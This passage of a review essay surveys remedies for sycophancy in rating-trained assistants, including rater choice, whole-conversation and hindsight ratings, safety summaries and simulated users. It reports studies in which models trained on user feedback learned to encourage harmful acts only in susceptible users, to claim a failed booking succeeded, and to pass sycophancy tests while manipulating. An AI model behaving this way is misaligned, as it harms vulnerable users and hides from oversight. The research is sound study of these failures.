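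To test that, a developer could train two copies of the same assistant on the same conversations, one using ratings of the final reply and the other using ratings of the whole conversation. If single-reply ratings cause the problem, the two copies should behave much alike in Hannah's first few exchanges and then diverge. *TurnWise* reports the closest existing result, which is that training on longer conversations improved a model's late answers. However, a model can learn to keep track of a long conversation without learning when to stop agreeing.

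## Trials of other ways to collect and use ratings

Researchers and companies have tried several remedies without first establishing how much of the problem single-reply ratings cause. Some changed who gives the ratings, what they rate or when they rate it. Others changed what the assistant remembers or what the developer does when raters disagree.

Better ratings can reduce sycophancy only to the extent that ratings cause it, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are the main cause. It tracked sycophancy through the training of three families of open models. On a test of whether a model gives way to a mistaken user, scores were already high before any preference training, which then lowered them in two families and raised them by 3.3 percentage points in the third. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, the untrained models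 scored lowest, but preference training added little or nothing to the later scores, so most of the rise must have come from other stages of training. Assistants that learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could behave differently, because those ratings are a different kind of preference data.

### Changing who rates

John Schulman suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply. Lambert quotes him calling the choice of labeller "important and understudied". The obvious remedy is to have someone else label the replies, but Lambert points out in his textbook that this is hardly practical for long conversations, which have to continue in real time. If the preferred reply decides what comes next, an outsider would have to read Hannah's message and choose a reply before she could write another. The outsider could instead compare replies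 afterwards, but nobody would know what Hannah would have written after the reply she never saw.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate replies in their own conversations with 21 language models. They talked about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the highest-rated model and rated two replies at each later turn.

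Participants earned £9 an hour in sessions that averaged 70 minutes, so wages came to about £16,000, or 23p for each of the 68,371 ratings. Users' ratings therefore need not be expensive. But the conversations averaged only 3.4 turns, and participants were paid to have them.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings together, and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. A third version had no extra training, and a fourth received a written description of the user. Then 530 of the original participants talked to all four without knowing which was which. One of the four topics was their own emotional well-being, which the original study had not assigned.

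| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with no extra training (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No extra training | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People's preference for the trained versions did not differ significantly in emotional conversations. But a language model that scored the replies from 1 to 10 rated the trained versions 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Their replies were also longer and more specific (by 0.46).

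The two trained versions outscored the other two by about 7 points on average. A rough estimate from the published figures, made by multiplying each change by its association with ratings, attributes about 2.2 of those points to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. These associations may not be causal, but they suggest that people rewarded useful detail more than flattery, and that training on their ratings increased both.

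The experiment doesn't answer Schulman's question. Answering it would require training another version on outsiders' ratings of the same replies, and that version could have become just as sycophantic.

An earlier experiment tested what could happen if a developer trained much harder on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged them. In another setting, it learned to say that a failed booking had gone through.

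The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. Among 1,000 therapy users, about 980 would get sound advice and the other 20 would get bad advice and approve of it, so neither average satisfaction nor a small sample of transcripts would look alarming. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

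Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training reduced the harm only slightly, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Having a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users were typical of real ones. They also put hints in the susceptible users' descriptions that these people were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, but a forty-turn conversation about a break-up could contain similar clues. A developer who replaced annotators with users would learn from Hannah whether a reply comforted her, but would also reward the assistant for finding out what she can be persuaded to approve of.

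### Rating more than one reply

Another remedy is to rate whole conversations. In *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated each turn of conversations that mixed text and images, then rated the conversation as a whole. Reward models learned people's preferences better from the turn ratings than directly from the whole-conversation ratings. But learning from whole conversations transferred to single turns more easily than the reverse, so turn ratings seem to miss something about the whole. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. Replacing human raters with AI to save money may therefore be risky, although these conversations concerned tasks such as image editing.

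Li and colleagues noted that most preference pairs differ only in the final turn, so they developed a way to produce pairs that can differ over several turns. They didn't need human labels because they designed one conversation in each pair to be worse. They cut an existing conversation at a random point and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. The assistant answered each message normally in the better version, but in the worse one it invented a slightly different request each time and answered that instead.

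They trained one reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs plus 73,000 ordinary ones, and a second on the ordinary pairs alone. Each model then guided an assistant through three turns by choosing among two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn. Gemini, now acting as the judge, preferred the conversations guided by the first model, by a margin that generally grew with the number of candidates. The added pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests single replies, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

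But the added pairs train a reward model to penalise one particular fault, failing to answer the user's request. An assistant that agrees with Hannah twenty times does what she wants every time, so these pairs wouldn't train a reward model to mark it down. A developer could build in a different fault, such as an assistant that becomes a little surer of the man's guilt with each reply. That would supply pairs in which harm builds up, but it would also train the reward model to penalise any growing certainty, even when a user is gradually recognising real abuse.

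In Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, the score of a reply depends on where it is likely to lead. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reply's reward is then the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − length penalty + engagement.

Task success measures how close the final document, program or answer comes to a known solution. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1. A language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. In one example, a user asked for a program but left out important details. A judge of single replies preferred an assistant that guessed them and wrote the code at once. The forward-looking reward was higher for an assistant that asked questions first, because the guesses led to a program that didn't work.

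The researchers also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. The assistant trained with this reward increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%. Ratings of the ordinary assistant fell later in the conversation, and one participant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The new assistant asked some unnecessary questions. In a separate test with questions that were already clear, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model.

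This method would be hard to apply to Hannah because a break-up has no known solution to compare with. Without the task-success term, the reward would consist of brevity and engagement, and the assistant might well increase her engagement by agreeing with her. Simulating further ahead also takes more computation. Wu and colleagues tried one to three turns and considered two the best compromise. Two turns are too few to reveal a message she sends the following evening.

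### Rating after the outcome

Hindsight ratings have the strongest evidence from real people. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shoppers were pleased with a chatbot that misled them, also tested their chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

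Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
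| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have looked equal to a developer who compared only their immediate ratings. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot were correlated with how well its users did. There was no significant correlation for the other chatbot, although a group of about 100 people is too small to rule out a weak one. This is some evidence that training an assistant to score well on a rating can make that rating less informative.

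Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes used in training needn't be perfectly realistic, because the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes as long as its reply can't influence those outcomes. In Hannah's case, though, a simulation would have to predict her former partner's behaviour from her description of him. If her account were one-sided, the simulated man would probably behave like a manipulator, and the reply that called him one would seem justified.

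Real hindsight is also incomplete, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. Similarly, if a guarded reply persuaded Hannah not to write to the man, she might never find out that he would have apologised. Later judgements may therefore reflect what users lose by acting on advice more often than what they lose by holding back, and training on them could make an assistant too cautious.

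Anderson and colleagues suggest ways to approximate the later outcomes of conversations with an assistant. In their example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks the answers delay an honest assessment. The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or keeping comfort separate from endorsement. Training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part takes more work, and comparing whole conversations by whether people later regretted them takes the most. Developers who use the feature scores would still need to collect some real outcomes to check them against.

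### Remembering earlier signs of risk

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes for cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. The company trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about previous conversations. A separate model writes the summaries, ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

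| Test conversations | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These results come from OpenAI's own tests, which used difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The company doesn't say how often ChatGPT responded safely before. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

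OpenAI also tested the summaries in everyday chats, where users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. These users had little reason to prefer either, since a note about suicidal thoughts rarely matters when someone wants a recipe. A preference test on ordinary conversations can't be expected to detect a benefit confined to rare ones, so a developer who relied on this test would have wrongly concluded that the summaries made no difference.

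In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. If a note wrongly recorded that Hannah had threatened her former partner, ChatGPT could treat an innocent question about his address as dangerous. The notes also cover only acute risks, so they could help if she had mentioned suicide the week before, but not if she had only asked the same question about him every night.

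### Keeping disagreement in the data

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asks whether developers treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal. The choice affects training even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose again that 55% of raters prefer the validating reply. If the developer keeps every individual label, the assistant ends up validating 88% of the time, as before.

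Suppose the developer asks five raters about each comparison and records only the majority's choice. The majority will prefer validation in about 59% of comparisons. The score difference grows from 0.20 to ln(0.593/0.407) ≈ 0.38, and the same training makes the assistant validate 98% of the time. Keeping all five labels avoids this extra distortion and costs nothing more, because the developer has already paid for them.

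A developer could go further and train a reward model to predict how much raters' opinions vary, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. The developer would still have to decide what to do when raters disagree widely. Favouring replies that almost nobody rates badly would probably make the assistant more guarded with Hannah, and the psychiatrist who feared that a cold reply would drive people away might object. Because the predictions would reveal this conflict, the developer would have to choose openly between the raters' priorities.

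Personalisation handles disagreement by learning what each user likes. In *PRISM-X*, the personalised model scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share enough preferences for pooled ratings to serve most of them well. They also note that adapting to individuals requires identifying them, while predicting a spread of opinion does not. But the scores measured what people liked, and the benefit of treating users differently could be larger for safety, as it would be for someone recovering from anorexia who asks for diet advice.

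### Simulated users and emotional conversations

Language models played the users in the training for *MUSIC*, *CollabLLM* and the hindsight experiment. To test how realistic such users are, Kirk and colleagues repeated *PRISM-X* with GPT-4o playing each participant using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the real users did. But they picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations instead of holding its own, it picked the favourite 40% of the time. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

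Simulated users were also much more sycophantic towards the assistant, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for real people. In conversations with real people, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to precede a more sycophantic one from the other, whereas with simulated users the assistant became less sycophantic after such a message. Training with simulated users could therefore miss the kind of mutual escalation that might move Hannah from doubt to certainty.

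The difference in variety between real and simulated conversations was largest when the topic was emotional well-being, where real people's conversations differed from one another most but the simulated ones stayed very similar. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers used a simple method, so better simulations may be possible, but a developer would first need to check them against real emotional conversations.

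Training on users' own ratings is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested with real people discussing their emotions. Those conversations were short, and nobody checked how the participants felt a month later. OpenAI tested its changes on artificial crises. The trials of *MUSIC*, *CollabLLM* and hindsight ratings did not involve emotional support, and reward models that keep the spread of labels appear to be untested on such conversations.

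### Privacy, delay and cost

To ask Hannah about the reply a month later, a company would have to keep her conversation and be able to contact her. The conversation also contains private details about her former partner, who never agreed to let the company keep them. Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring long-term outcomes could encourage surveillance. They reply that companies already train for engagement and similar measures, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. They want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible.

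People seem to care how a company learns about them. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of personalisation methods at 74 out of 100 when the methods asked for their preferences, and 53 when they inferred things about them. They were least comfortable with the use of physiological responses and psychological characteristics. These ratings suggest that a follow-up question would be more acceptable than an assistant quietly assessing how vulnerable Hannah was, although participants might accept more inference if its purpose were safety. Voluntary follow-ups would also miss people who had stopped using the assistant because of what happened.

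Delay also causes a technical problem. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the replies come from a model closely related to the one in training. After a month, the developer may have replaced the version that answered Hannah. Her judgement would still be useful for testing whether a new version repeats the old one's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them.

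Cost is a weaker objection for a large company. Suppose 10% of users regret acting on an assistant's personal advice and a new version reduces this to 8%. A randomised test would need answers from about 3,200 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $10 each, the answers would cost $64,000. Lambert describes a contract for about $500,000 of preference data as a smaller one. Detecting harm that affects one user in a thousand would require far more people, and a small developer might not have enough users.

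Changing the assistant's instructions or interface while leaving its training unchanged would take even less work. Anderson and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because training for approval would keep working against the instructions. But the prompts in *FIGS* sharply reduced sycophancy without retraining, though one of them also made assistants colder, so instructions may achieve more than Anderson and colleagues expect.

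### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that an assistant trained for people's long-term good would impose its developer's idea of a good life. Hannah asked for support, and a company that has never met her would decide that she needed a challenge instead. Many users would also find such an assistant preachy and stop using it.

Anderson and colleagues answer that companies should offer this as an option and keep the ordinary assistant available. Users could choose among a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's goals, and the user could overrule it or change its role at any time. They admit that some paternalism would remain, since default settings and flattering labels also steer people.

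Letting users choose between the coach and the concierge addresses the complaint about coercion, but it protects them less. Hannah might choose the coach early in the evening and switch to the concierge at one in the morning, when she most wants to hear that she is right. The company could let her lock in her earlier choice, but holding her to it against her wishes that night would be paternalistic again.

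Training on immediate approval isn't neutral either, because it puts Hannah's judgement that night ahead of what she will think in a month, and she never chose that priority. Using her later judgement at least makes the standard hers and not the company's, although the assistant may have influenced that judgement too.

The objection is also stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. An assistant that pressed Hannah to forgive the man, or to leave him alone, would be interfering in her decision, while one that declined to state his motives as fact would only be limiting its claims to what it could know. It could still tell her that reading her phone violated her privacy, comfort her about the lie, and let her decide what kind of man he was.
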